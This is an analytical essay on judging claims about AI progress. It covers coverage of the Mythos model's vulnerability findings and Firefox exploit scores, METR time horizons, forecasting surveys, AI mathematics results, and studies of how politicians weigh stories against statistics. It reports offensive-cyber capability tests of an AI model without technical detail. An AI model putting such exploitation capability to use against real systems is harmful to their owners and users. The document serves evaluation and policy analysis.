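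Finding a vulnerability is different from breaking into a system, and short accounts tend to lose the difference. In The Express Tribune, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) had a careful headline, but the line below it presented Warner's words as the NSA chief's own. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, made clear that this was a test and not an outside breach. ControlAI's text also says it was a test but states the break-in as fact, even though the text mentions events in July and so came after the official's clarification.

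The public evidence for a break-in is Senator Warner's account of what a general told him. Warner may still be right, since he could have heard details that the official left out, and the NSA declined to comment. But his remark describes how quickly one model worked, which doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

The same Associated Press story quotes a letter to the government in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, the test is better evidence of what several models could do by then than of a leap by one company, and a committee worried about hacking would still have reason for concern.

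### The argument over Mythos's Firefox score

The same problem had arisen in April, in coverage of a published test of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Some accounts repeated these percentages with little else. Anthropic had tested the model on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's important defences, and nearly all of the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

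Critics of the coverage have a good point. The claim that "AI can now break into Firefox 72% of the time" is false, and even the 4.4% figure applies only to the weakened version. The correction's effect on the apparent rate of progress is less clear. Dividing Mythos's 72% by Opus 4.6's 1% gives a 72-fold improvement, but using 4.4% instead would put Mythos at a disadvantage, because Opus 4.6 was tested with the two easy bugs still present. A fair comparison needs both models' scores without those bugs.

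The critics also say that journalists and researchers too often treat company announcements as neutral reports, and that Anthropic had a reason to create excitement about an unreleased model before selling shares to the public. Defenders reply that warning business customers that a product may be dangerous, and publishing a long document about its faults, would be strange advertising. They add that people have confidently announced fundamental limits to language models for years and have often been wrong. Anthropic's motives are hard to establish from outside, but its document included the conditions of the Firefox test, so anyone who repeated the 72% figure could have included them.

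Another complaint concerns reliability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, accepts that Mythos is far better at coding than its predecessors. But in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls 50% success "a low bar" and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. If METR's curve for GPT-5 keeps its shape at higher success rates, the model's time horizon would shrink from more than two hours at 50% to about four minutes at 95% and 30 seconds at 99%. Few tests can confirm such figures, because a handful of badly written tasks would keep any model below 99%.

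### Matching the claim to the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the problem to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The guide separates a *criterion*, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a *construct*, which it can't, such as intelligence. A high score on GPQA supports the claim that a model answers difficult multiple-choice science questions, but a claim of "graduate-level reasoning" is about a construct and needs much more evidence.

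The questions work equally well on claims that make AI look good and claims that make it look bad:

| Claim | What the evidence covers | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos quickly found flaws in secure government systems | An official's account of a joint test | Yes, if the official is right |
| Mythos broke into nearly all of an agency's classified systems within hours | A senator's secondhand remark | Not established |
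| Agents can do nearly half of OpenAI's research | Tasks of two to four hours that researchers chose to delegate | No |
| Agents fail at 75% of tasks writing code to run models | The share not finished without human intervention | No, since agents finished some with help |
| Models are less reliable than people on easy questions | Repeated tries for models, one try per question for people | Not tested |

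All five claims are about the level of ability. A claim about the rate needs matching tests at two dates.

### Two rates from the same data

OpenAI's figures come fairly close to meeting that standard because they use the same method for March and October. They show less ability than most demonstrations suggest, but in seven months the success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose 2.7-fold on the longer tasks.

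How fast this is depends on how much reliability someone needs. Fitting the same kind of curve to each month's two success rates gives these rough horizons:

| Chance of success | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon doubled at nearly the rate METR estimates for models released since 2023, which is once every 131 days. The 80% horizon barely changed, which fits Naam's finding that it grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The 80% estimate is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks of about 15 minutes from data on tasks of two to eight hours. Impossible tasks could also have kept it low even as the agents improved.

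The first row is closer to the data. A demonstration of an agent completing a three-hour task would exaggerate the agent's level of ability. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish 54% of tasks of about that length on their own, down from 77% in March.

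## Where examples understate progress

Someone who still judges the AI of 2026 by a failure from 2023 will underestimate both what it can do and how much it has changed, even if the example was accurate at the time. People can also miss recent progress because it happens in work they can't judge.

### Two failures that went out of date

The claim that language models can't do arithmetic used to be fair. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, recall that in 2021 all AI systems struggled with simple grade-school word problems. By March 2023 GPT-4 could get about 92% of such problems right. Multiplying long numbers stayed difficult for longer. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, remembers people mocking the best models for doing it unreliably, and links to a paper from May 2023. In a more recent arithmetic test by the programmer Simon Willison, a model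 got 167 of 169 calculations right with one attempt at each, and some of them involved 13-digit numbers. (Anyone who wants a fresh example of AI failing at arithmetic still has two to choose from.)

People who follow AI seem to have mostly dropped this complaint. When OpenAI announced ten mathematics research results in August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the gloating in the past tense in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But a lawmaker who heard the joke in 2023 and hasn't thought about it since has had no reason to drop it.

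A second claim, that AI can't solve mathematical problems that need creativity, went out of date much faster. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from early 2026, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, was a good baseline for what AI could do, and that models had not yet solved problems that called for creativity. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* judges that Litt's assessment was obsolete by May, when OpenAI announced its unit distance result. In late July, mathematicians announced that two more conjectures were false, one of them 153 years old. OpenAI's ten results followed on 1 August, and the company said finding all ten cost roughly $2,000.

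Litt was reasonably describing the models of that month, but repeating such a description without its date is a problem. Some people also made the stronger claim that language models can only fill gaps in what humans already know, and were still making it in online discussions of reports that AI had solved an open problem.

Part of the reason is that nobody has a test for creativity. The claim about arithmetic became clearly false once models got the sums right, but people can still argue about whether a proof is original. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer, who found a trick from his own work in two of the solutions, called them "deeply creative", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Leech and colleagues quote a much less favourable verdict, "nothing much", on the originality of the most celebrated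 paper in the batch, which describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A sceptic can therefore accept every proof and still say that AI isn't creative, which may be right but is no longer a claim about which problems AI can solve.

### Progress that most people can't judge

Anyone could notice when chatbots began writing fluent paragraphs, or when image generators stopped drawing hands with extra fingers. But a 2023 chatbot could already write a decent letter to a constituent, and a 2026 model's letter won't look much better. Like the easy task in the earlier example that went from 95% to 99.9%, letter-writing has little room to show improvement. Most of the later gains are in tasks like finding security flaws or proving theorems.

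Few people can assess that work directly. In *Mathslopapocalypse*, Grossman (2026) recalls asking a specialist in an obscure branch of mathematics how many people in the world could understand her work. The specialist answered, "Maybe 20 or 30." The October papers covered most broad areas of mathematics, so even a professional mathematician could judge only a small part of them.

The celebrated paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros whose exact positions are undecided all lie in a vertical strip, and until October mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing sliver of it. The new proof excludes them from a quarter of the strip. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Most legislators would find the paper about as impressive as any of the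 other 371.

A layperson also can't tell a correct proof from a wrong one that looks just as learned. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day and revised 14 more. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's Claude models. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines. A computer can check the formal proof, but lawmakers won't read it, so they will have to rely on what mathematicians tell them or on the fame of the problem.

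The examples that an audience can judge for itself, such as a cloned voice or a chatty phone call, show abilities that already looked good a year or two ago. Even an honest briefer who uses only these examples may leave people thinking that progress has slowed.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

Past forecasts can show whether informed people underestimate AI progress. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They included experts in each subject and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so it ended shortly before ChatGPT came out.

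By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three of these questions were about the best scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

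| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. But both overestimated progress on climate, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. So the forecasters weren't simply cautious about all technology.

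The four AI results are weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be, because a general speed-up in language models would raise all of them at once. The forecasters may have made one large error rather than four. Superforecasters and experts were also almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the table doesn't show that AI experts are better forecasters in general.

A formula that continued the existing trend did better than the individual forecasters. The institute notes that this was partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that extending the line on a chart of past scores would have been a reasonable way for a policymaker in 2022 to forecast progress.

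### The expert panel

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and other fields, and include 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

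Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so AI had apparently made five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

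That comparison is striking but less reliable than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more problems than those models had between them.

Chance can greatly affect a score on only 15 problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would still get at least five right, or 33%, about 5% of the time. The forecast was also for the best score by any model. If ten models of that ability each took a separate set of 15 problems during the year, there would be a 39% chance that at least one scored 33% or higher. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but this result alone doesn't show that they were wrong by five years.

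In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average change among people who answered both times:

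| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The people who follow AI closely raised their forecasts, while the public barely changed theirs. This is what one would expect if recent progress were hard for laypeople to see, but the public may instead have noticed the progress and doubted that it would change society much. In any case, 74% of people in the survey stayed within one point of their first answer.

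The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for December.

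The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's original estimate from 2025. METR had already measured a faster pace for the 50% horizon, a doubling every 131 days. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. As in the tournament, extending the recent trend would have been much closer than the experts' forecast.

The public did almost as well as the experts here, perhaps because all three groups started from the same published number. They disagreed much more about when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

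Even with these revisions, many experts don't expect AI to match human professionals soon. The panel defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it around 2050. The panel's agreement could lag behind the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected how it had presented another question of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary of a different survey made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did.

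### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. In December 2024, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra recorded her predictions for the end of 2025. When she reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, on which OpenAI announced its jump to about 25% a week after her forecast.

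She was far too pessimistic about revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times 12) to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. She suspects the survey's starting figure was too low, at $4.5 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Applying her expected growth to the higher figure would give about $24 billion, which is much closer but still too low.

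Cotra was one of 421 people who took the survey. The group as a whole did well on benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
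| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of the three companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The scenario *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about software repairs. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

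These forecasters were not the ones who made the mistakes in 2022, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone learned from them. The survey recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably among the people most bullish about AI, and their benchmark forecasts were roughly right. A typical legislator is unlikely to be as bullish.

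The revenue result is also some evidence against the common complaint that AI improves on benchmarks without becoming much more useful. A company can earn more without making its AI more capable, by selling harder or raising prices, but customers rarely pay nearly five times as much in a year for something that hasn't become more useful to them.

Cotra keeps careful records of her forecasts, but those for 2026 seem to have been too low, after the previous year's were too high. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon by December was 24 hours, and METR's November estimate was about a working week, though on a new set of tasks. She also thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to write from scratch a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. The October papers appear to have proved this wrong. She was about 80% confident in each prediction of this kind, so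 she expected some to fail.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

A list of problems can give a better idea of the rate of progress if someone chooses the problems without looking at which ones AI has solved. djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

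Ranking problems by mentions means that nobody has to decide which ones are important, and a company can't get an easy result onto the list by calling it a breakthrough. However, it favours fields that publish many papers. It can also favour solved problems, because a solution leads to a burst of papers about the problem, so it is safer to count only mentions from before the solution.

The size of the speed-up depends on the comparison. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of these problems in six months, a rate of 64 a year. That is 16 times the old record and more than 68 times the average from 1992 to 2025, which was less than one a year. A briefer could quote either figure, but the rate can't last, because only 68 problems are left and at 64 a year they would all be resolved within 13 months.

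*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by AI Impacts, used a list of notable conjectures collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. It estimated their half-life at about 100 years, meaning that half remain open a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, about 21 of 100 problems would be solved in 34 years, which fits djbinder's count of fewer than 32. In six months, the expected number would be about a third of one problem. If the rest of the 100 kept being solved at the recent pace, their half-life would be about 11 months. AI Impacts warns of biases in its data, but they would have to be enormous to explain the difference between 100 years and 11 months.

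AI is clearly solving famous problems at a higher rate than before, but that doesn't mean its mathematical ability has improved at the same rate. Suppose the difficulty of the 100 problems follows a bell curve, and AI's ability starts three standard deviations below the average problem and rises by one each year. It would solve about 2 problems in the first year, 14 in the second and 34 in the third. Steady improvement would look like a sudden surge because most of the problems are of middling difficulty.

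Effort has risen too. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model to get the October results, according to Leech and colleagues. It reported results on 372 (9.3%) and counted 63% of those as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried. No group of mathematicians has ever attempted 4,000 open problems at once. Some of the 32 may have been solved because an AI system was finally used to work on them at length. djbinder also points out that many of the recent solutions came from people working with a lot of AI help.

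Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They were also 21% of the October batch. These figures contradict the popular claim, used to play down the results, that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples. If it were, it would be disproving many conjectures and proving few.

The count is weak evidence about other fields. Computers can check proofs, so a model can quickly discard thousands of failed attempts, but nobody can check a pension reform or a cancer drug that way. Even within mathematics, it was unclear for a while how far the success would spread. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that mathematicians were studying what made those problems unusual. The October papers covered most areas of mathematics, which settled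 part of that question.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually contributes to science and technology, and history supports him. But that contribution can take a long time, and a committee that wants to know about jobs or hospitals over the next two years needs evidence about those. For that purpose, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* is right to call AI's mathematical discoveries an "existence proof".

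### What a surprise can correct

Even an existence proof can improve a forecast if it shows something that the forecaster thought was unlikely to exist yet. For example, before the Olympiad result, a policymaker in 2022 might have considered three views of AI progress. On the slow view, AI had a 2% chance of reaching gold level by July 2025, close to the superforecasters' estimate. The chance was 40% on the fast view and 60% on the very fast view. The policymaker might have given the slow view an 80% probability of being right and the other two 10% each.

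When AI reaches gold level, the policymaker can multiply each view's starting weight by the chance it gave to that result, then scale the three answers to add up to 100%:

| View | Before | Chance it gave to gold | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 2% | 14% |
| Fast | 10% | 40% | 34% |
| Very fast | 10% | 60% | 52% |

One example has nearly ruled out the slow view, but it favours the very fast view over the fast one by only 1.5 to 1. Those two views could imply quite different policies, and choosing between them would require repeated measurements, such as METR's. The result may also be surprising partly because people overestimated how hard Olympiad problems are for AI. If so, it should change the policymaker's beliefs about which tasks are hard for AI more than their beliefs about how fast AI is improving.

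The calculation works because the forecasters answered the question in 2022, three years before anyone knew the result. Failed predictions that a briefer collects afterwards, as Karnofsky did, are weaker evidence. What the audience already believes also matters. A lawmaker whose idea of AI comes from a bad email summary in 2023 may learn a great deal from the medal. But Cotra's benchmark forecasts at the end of 2024 were already too high, and a vivid success that month could easily have pushed them higher.

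## How politicians and officials weigh stories against statistics

One vivid AI success may change a politician's forecast, depending partly on how politicians treat vivid cases in general. Researchers have studied this mostly with hospitals, taxes and social programmes. They call a story about one person or case *episodic information* and a summary of many cases *statistical information*. In their experiments, politicians sometimes gave a story far too much weight, but statistics also changed officials' minds and, in Brazil, what their governments did.

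### The hospital with hardly any complaints

The most direct test on politicians is *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025), which surveyed about 300 elected officials in Chile, 93% of them in local rather than national posts. Cruz preregistered three experiments, committing to the hypotheses and design before seeing any results.

In the first experiment, each politician read about Jorge, who had just had treatment at his local public hospital. Half of them read that staff had treated Jorge badly and that he would never go back, but that only about 1% of the hospital's users complained. The other half read that Jorge's experience was excellent and that he would always use the hospital, but that about 20% of users complained. The politicians then rated the hospital from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.3 among those who read about the bad experience and the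 1% complaint rate, and 6.8 among those who read about the excellent experience and the 20% rate.

A politician could reasonably take Jorge seriously. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the hospital is hiding complaints and that its true rate is 20% rather than 1%. If Jorge is a random patient, his bad experience is 20 times as likely at the higher rate, so hearing about it raises that 10% to 69%. But the Chilean politicians rated the hospital 2.5 points below one that openly reported 20%, which even this much suspicion would not justify.

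The experiment cannot establish Cruz's conclusion that politicians "consistently ignore statistical information". The two groups read different stories and different complaint rates, and there was no control group, so the gap of 2.5 points is the effect of the story minus the effect of the statistic. If the change of story accounted for all 2.5 points, the politicians ignored the complaint rate. But the same gap would appear if the story had an effect of 4.5 points and the complaint rate an effect of 2, in which case they paid attention to the statistic but gave the story more weight. An experiment with all four combinations of story and statistic could distinguish these cases, but Cruz expected too few replies to fill four groups.

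Politicians may also have found the 20% figure unremarkable if they knew that about 17% of patients in Chile's municipal health services are dissatisfied. That would help explain why the second hospital did well, but not why a hospital with a 1% complaint rate scored 4.3. Perhaps 1% didn't sound impressive either, since many unhappy patients never complain. The story also always came before the statistic, so the order may have affected the results, although Cruz cites research that order rarely matters much in texts this short.

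Only 11–13% of the politicians the survey reached gave usable answers, and women and left-wing politicians were overrepresented. The effect was similar across the subgroups Cruz checked, but each subgroup had so few people that this is only mildly reassuring.

Cruz also gave the hospital text to 1,325 Chilean citizens and found that politicians reacted to the bad story slightly more strongly than citizens did. This comparison was not part of the preregistered plan. Both groups rated the hospital about the same when Jorge was happy. When he was unhappy, citizens rated it 4.8, citizens with higher education 5.0 and politicians 4.3.

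Another of the experiments found no clear effect. Politicians chose whether they would rather read a newspaper article on wildfires or one on drought. For half of them, the wildfire headline quoted a victim and the drought headline described the general problem, and the other half saw the reverse. In one group 79% chose the drought article, and in the other 86% did, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Because a large majority preferred the drought article under either wording, the headlines had little room to change their choice, so the result is weak evidence that personal stories fail to attract politicians' attention.

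### Numbers that changed minds

Research findings can change what politicians do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at a convention in Brazil attended by the mayors of 1,818 municipalities in the study. The researchers invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials of a cheap policy, sending people letters to remind them to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending the letters 15 to 24 months later, and attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to do so.

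Averaged over everyone invited, including the majority who didn't attend, the gain is about four percentage points, which is large for one optional session held more than a year earlier. The mayors may have responded not to the research results but to learning that such letters exist, or to being reminded of unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues doubt the first explanation because a third of the control group already sent letters, and the second because the session had no effect on another common way of collecting taxes. The experiment shows that research can change policy, but because no group of mayors heard a story instead, it doesn't show whether a good anecdote would have changed policy more.

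In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result, and gave up more for larger studies. On average, they moved their own estimates towards the study's finding, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

In *These 3 barriers make it hard for policymakers to use the evidence*, Callen, Khan and colleagues directly compared stories with numbers in a survey of 1,509 civil servants in Pakistan. They supported various government policies with either one person's story or figures from a representative survey or experiment. Both kinds of evidence increased support for the policies, but the figures increased it significantly more on average. Figures did much better than stories for cutting customs tariffs and privatising the postal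 service. The story did better for monitoring teachers' attendance and school facilities, a policy that a parent said had improved their child's education.

These civil servants were willing to follow numbers but often misread them. Callen and colleagues showed them a table of farmers' harvests. Among farmers who used a new seed, about three times as many had seen their yields rise as fall, while among those who kept the old seed it was about five times as many. The old seed had therefore done better, but the civil servants' answers were no more accurate than guesses. Many had compared the raw numbers of farmers without working out the ratios. In another study, only 41% of American adults answered this kind of question correctly. An official who makes this mistake would also be impressed by 40 successful AI phone calls without asking whether there had been 50 calls or 5,000.

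Elected officials in the United States also responded to good evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 mayors, councillors, county commissioners and school board officials. Each saw strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, drawn from several studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Support barely changed when the evidence was weak, meaning a single small study or an anecdotal report, such as a local news story about one programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

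This looks like the opposite of the Chilean result, but the weak evidence mixed anecdotes with small studies, so the effect of the anecdotes alone is unknown. A news item about a programme is also much duller than Jorge's story. And the Chilean politicians judged the quality of a service, where one user's experience is relevant, while the Americans said whether they supported a policy.

### When stories win

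A more general explanation for the mixed results comes from *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which combined earlier experiments from 61 papers comparing how persuasive anecdotes and statistics are. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the subject was a severe threat, concerned health or affected them personally, while statistics were more persuasive when people were less engaged.

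The studies of officials fit this quite well. Stories had the advantage when the subject was a patient whom hospital staff had treated badly or a parent worried about a child's schooling. Statistics had the advantage when it was customs tariffs or the post office, and a letter about unpaid tax is also unlikely to stir much emotion. However, this pattern was noticed afterwards in a handful of cases, and the studies were not designed to test it.

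If the pattern holds for AI, the effect of an example should depend on the briefing's subject. CivAI's demonstration to California's legislators presented a threat and included a copy of Assembly member Lowenthal's voice, so it met two of the conditions under which anecdotes persuade people more than statistics do. A briefing on whether AI could speed up the processing of planning applications meets none of them, and an error rate might be more persuasive there than a story. People who argue about catastrophic risk from AI would then have the strongest reason to use anecdotes, and their audience would be the most likely to give those anecdotes too much weight.

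### A day later

Most of these experiments measured people's opinions within minutes. A lawmaker may vote on AI months after a briefing, and by then the briefing's effect depends on what they still remember.

Cruz tested whether politicians remembered a story better than a statistic. At the start of a survey, half of them read about Juan, who had complained about Chile's tax service, and the other half read the percentage of users who complained. After a series of unrelated questions, they wrote down what they remembered. Coders who didn't know which text each person had read scored the answers 0 for nothing relevant, 1 for a vague memory and 2 for a specific one. The average was 0.79 for the story and 0.59 for the statistic, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). Politicians remembered little of either text, since both averages were below the score for a vague memory.

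In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked 985 people, recruited online, to guess how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. The participants knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%. For one product they got a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they got a single review with a story, such as a diner's account of stale fish, collapsing sushi rolls and a rude waiter. For a third they got no information. They guessed once straight away and again the next day.

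| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the guess, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average change still present a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| People who recalled what kind of information it was and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

The statistics had slightly more influence than the stories at first, but less than half as much a day later. The published version of the paper, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that the influence of statistics fell by 73% and that of stories by 32%. Only 7% of participants could recall the exact statistic.

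Graeber and colleagues measured beliefs twice, which let them separate how persuasive a story is from how memorable it is. Stories had an advantage over statistics only on the second day. Among people who correctly remembered what they had read, the effects of stories and statistics lasted almost equally well. Statistics lost influence mostly because people forgot them altogether.

Graeber and colleagues favour an explanation called *interference*, in which similar memories get in one another's way. Fractions of positive reviews resemble one another, whereas a story about collapsing sushi rolls resembles few other memories. When the researchers raised the number of products from one to three and then to six, the gap between stories and statistics widened. Stories also became harder to remember when they were similar. A legislator who hears a dozen percentages in a day is in a worse position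 than the participants with six products. A legislator who has already seen several deepfake demonstrations may not remember which one was recent.

When Graeber and colleagues asked people to imagine a typical review to go with a statistic, the statistic had no more effect at first, but more of its effect remained the next day. *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023), their policy brief, recommends pairing statistics with anecdotes that agree with them. It also recommends using statistics when the audience is about to act and stories when there will be a delay. The second recommendation is good advice for persuading people, but it is rather worrying when the audience is lawmakers, because an unrepresentative story lasts just as well and could mislead them.

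The participants were members of the public guessing about imaginary products, and most bills are under consideration for much longer than one day. The experiment with Chilean politicians suggests the same conclusion, but it lasted only as long as it took to complete a survey.

A story can still influence people who remember that it is irrelevant. In Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), *Learning From False Stories*, participants estimated what share of analysts had rated a company positively. They saw one analyst's verdict, sometimes with a short story attached, and later learned that the verdict concerned a different company. They should then have returned to their original estimates, but their new estimates were off by about 1 percentage point after a verdict alone and by 4.2 points after one with a story. The extra effect of stories persisted when people knew from the start that the information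 was irrelevant, but disappeared when the story used neutral language. People were also more confident in their estimates after stories, although these estimates were worse.

About a third of the stories' extra effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. An error of four points out of a hundred is small, but if a lawmaker heard that Mythos "broke into" classified systems and then read the official's correction, they may keep a little of the first impression without noticing.

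### How officials read the numbers

Replacing anecdotes with statistics would help less if officials misread the statistics. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied this at workshops run by two international development banks. Of 526 eligible policymakers, aid staff and researchers, 162 took part. They first estimated the probability of various effects of a development programme. They then saw a study's result with its *confidence interval*, a range that indicates how precise the result is, and estimated the probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied both the result and the width of the interval.

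A perfectly rational person would revise their estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

Here k, the weight they give the study, is the variance of their old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance, so an imprecise study gets less weight. Suppose someone expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds a rise of 5 points. If the study's variance is 1, k is 0.8 and the new estimate is 4.6 points. If its variance is 16, k is 0.2 and the new estimate is 3.4. Someone who doesn't look at the interval might give both studies a weight of 0.5 and arrive at 4 each time, which is too low for the precise study and too high for the imprecise one.

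The participants responded too little to the width of the interval. They also revised their estimates more after good news about a programme than after bad news. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two biases together could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than they should, and to consider a range of plausible effects that is 31% too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they started with higher expectations and more certainty, despite knowing less about the programmes.

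The evidence for a good-news bias is mixed. Hjort and colleagues looked for it among Brazilian officials and didn't find it, though their test wasn't very precise. It is also unclear what counts as good news in AI, since rapid progress may please one legislator and horrify another. The finding that officials neglect confidence intervals applies more easily to AI. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a very wide interval, so an official who gives it as much weight as a precise measurement will trust it far too much.

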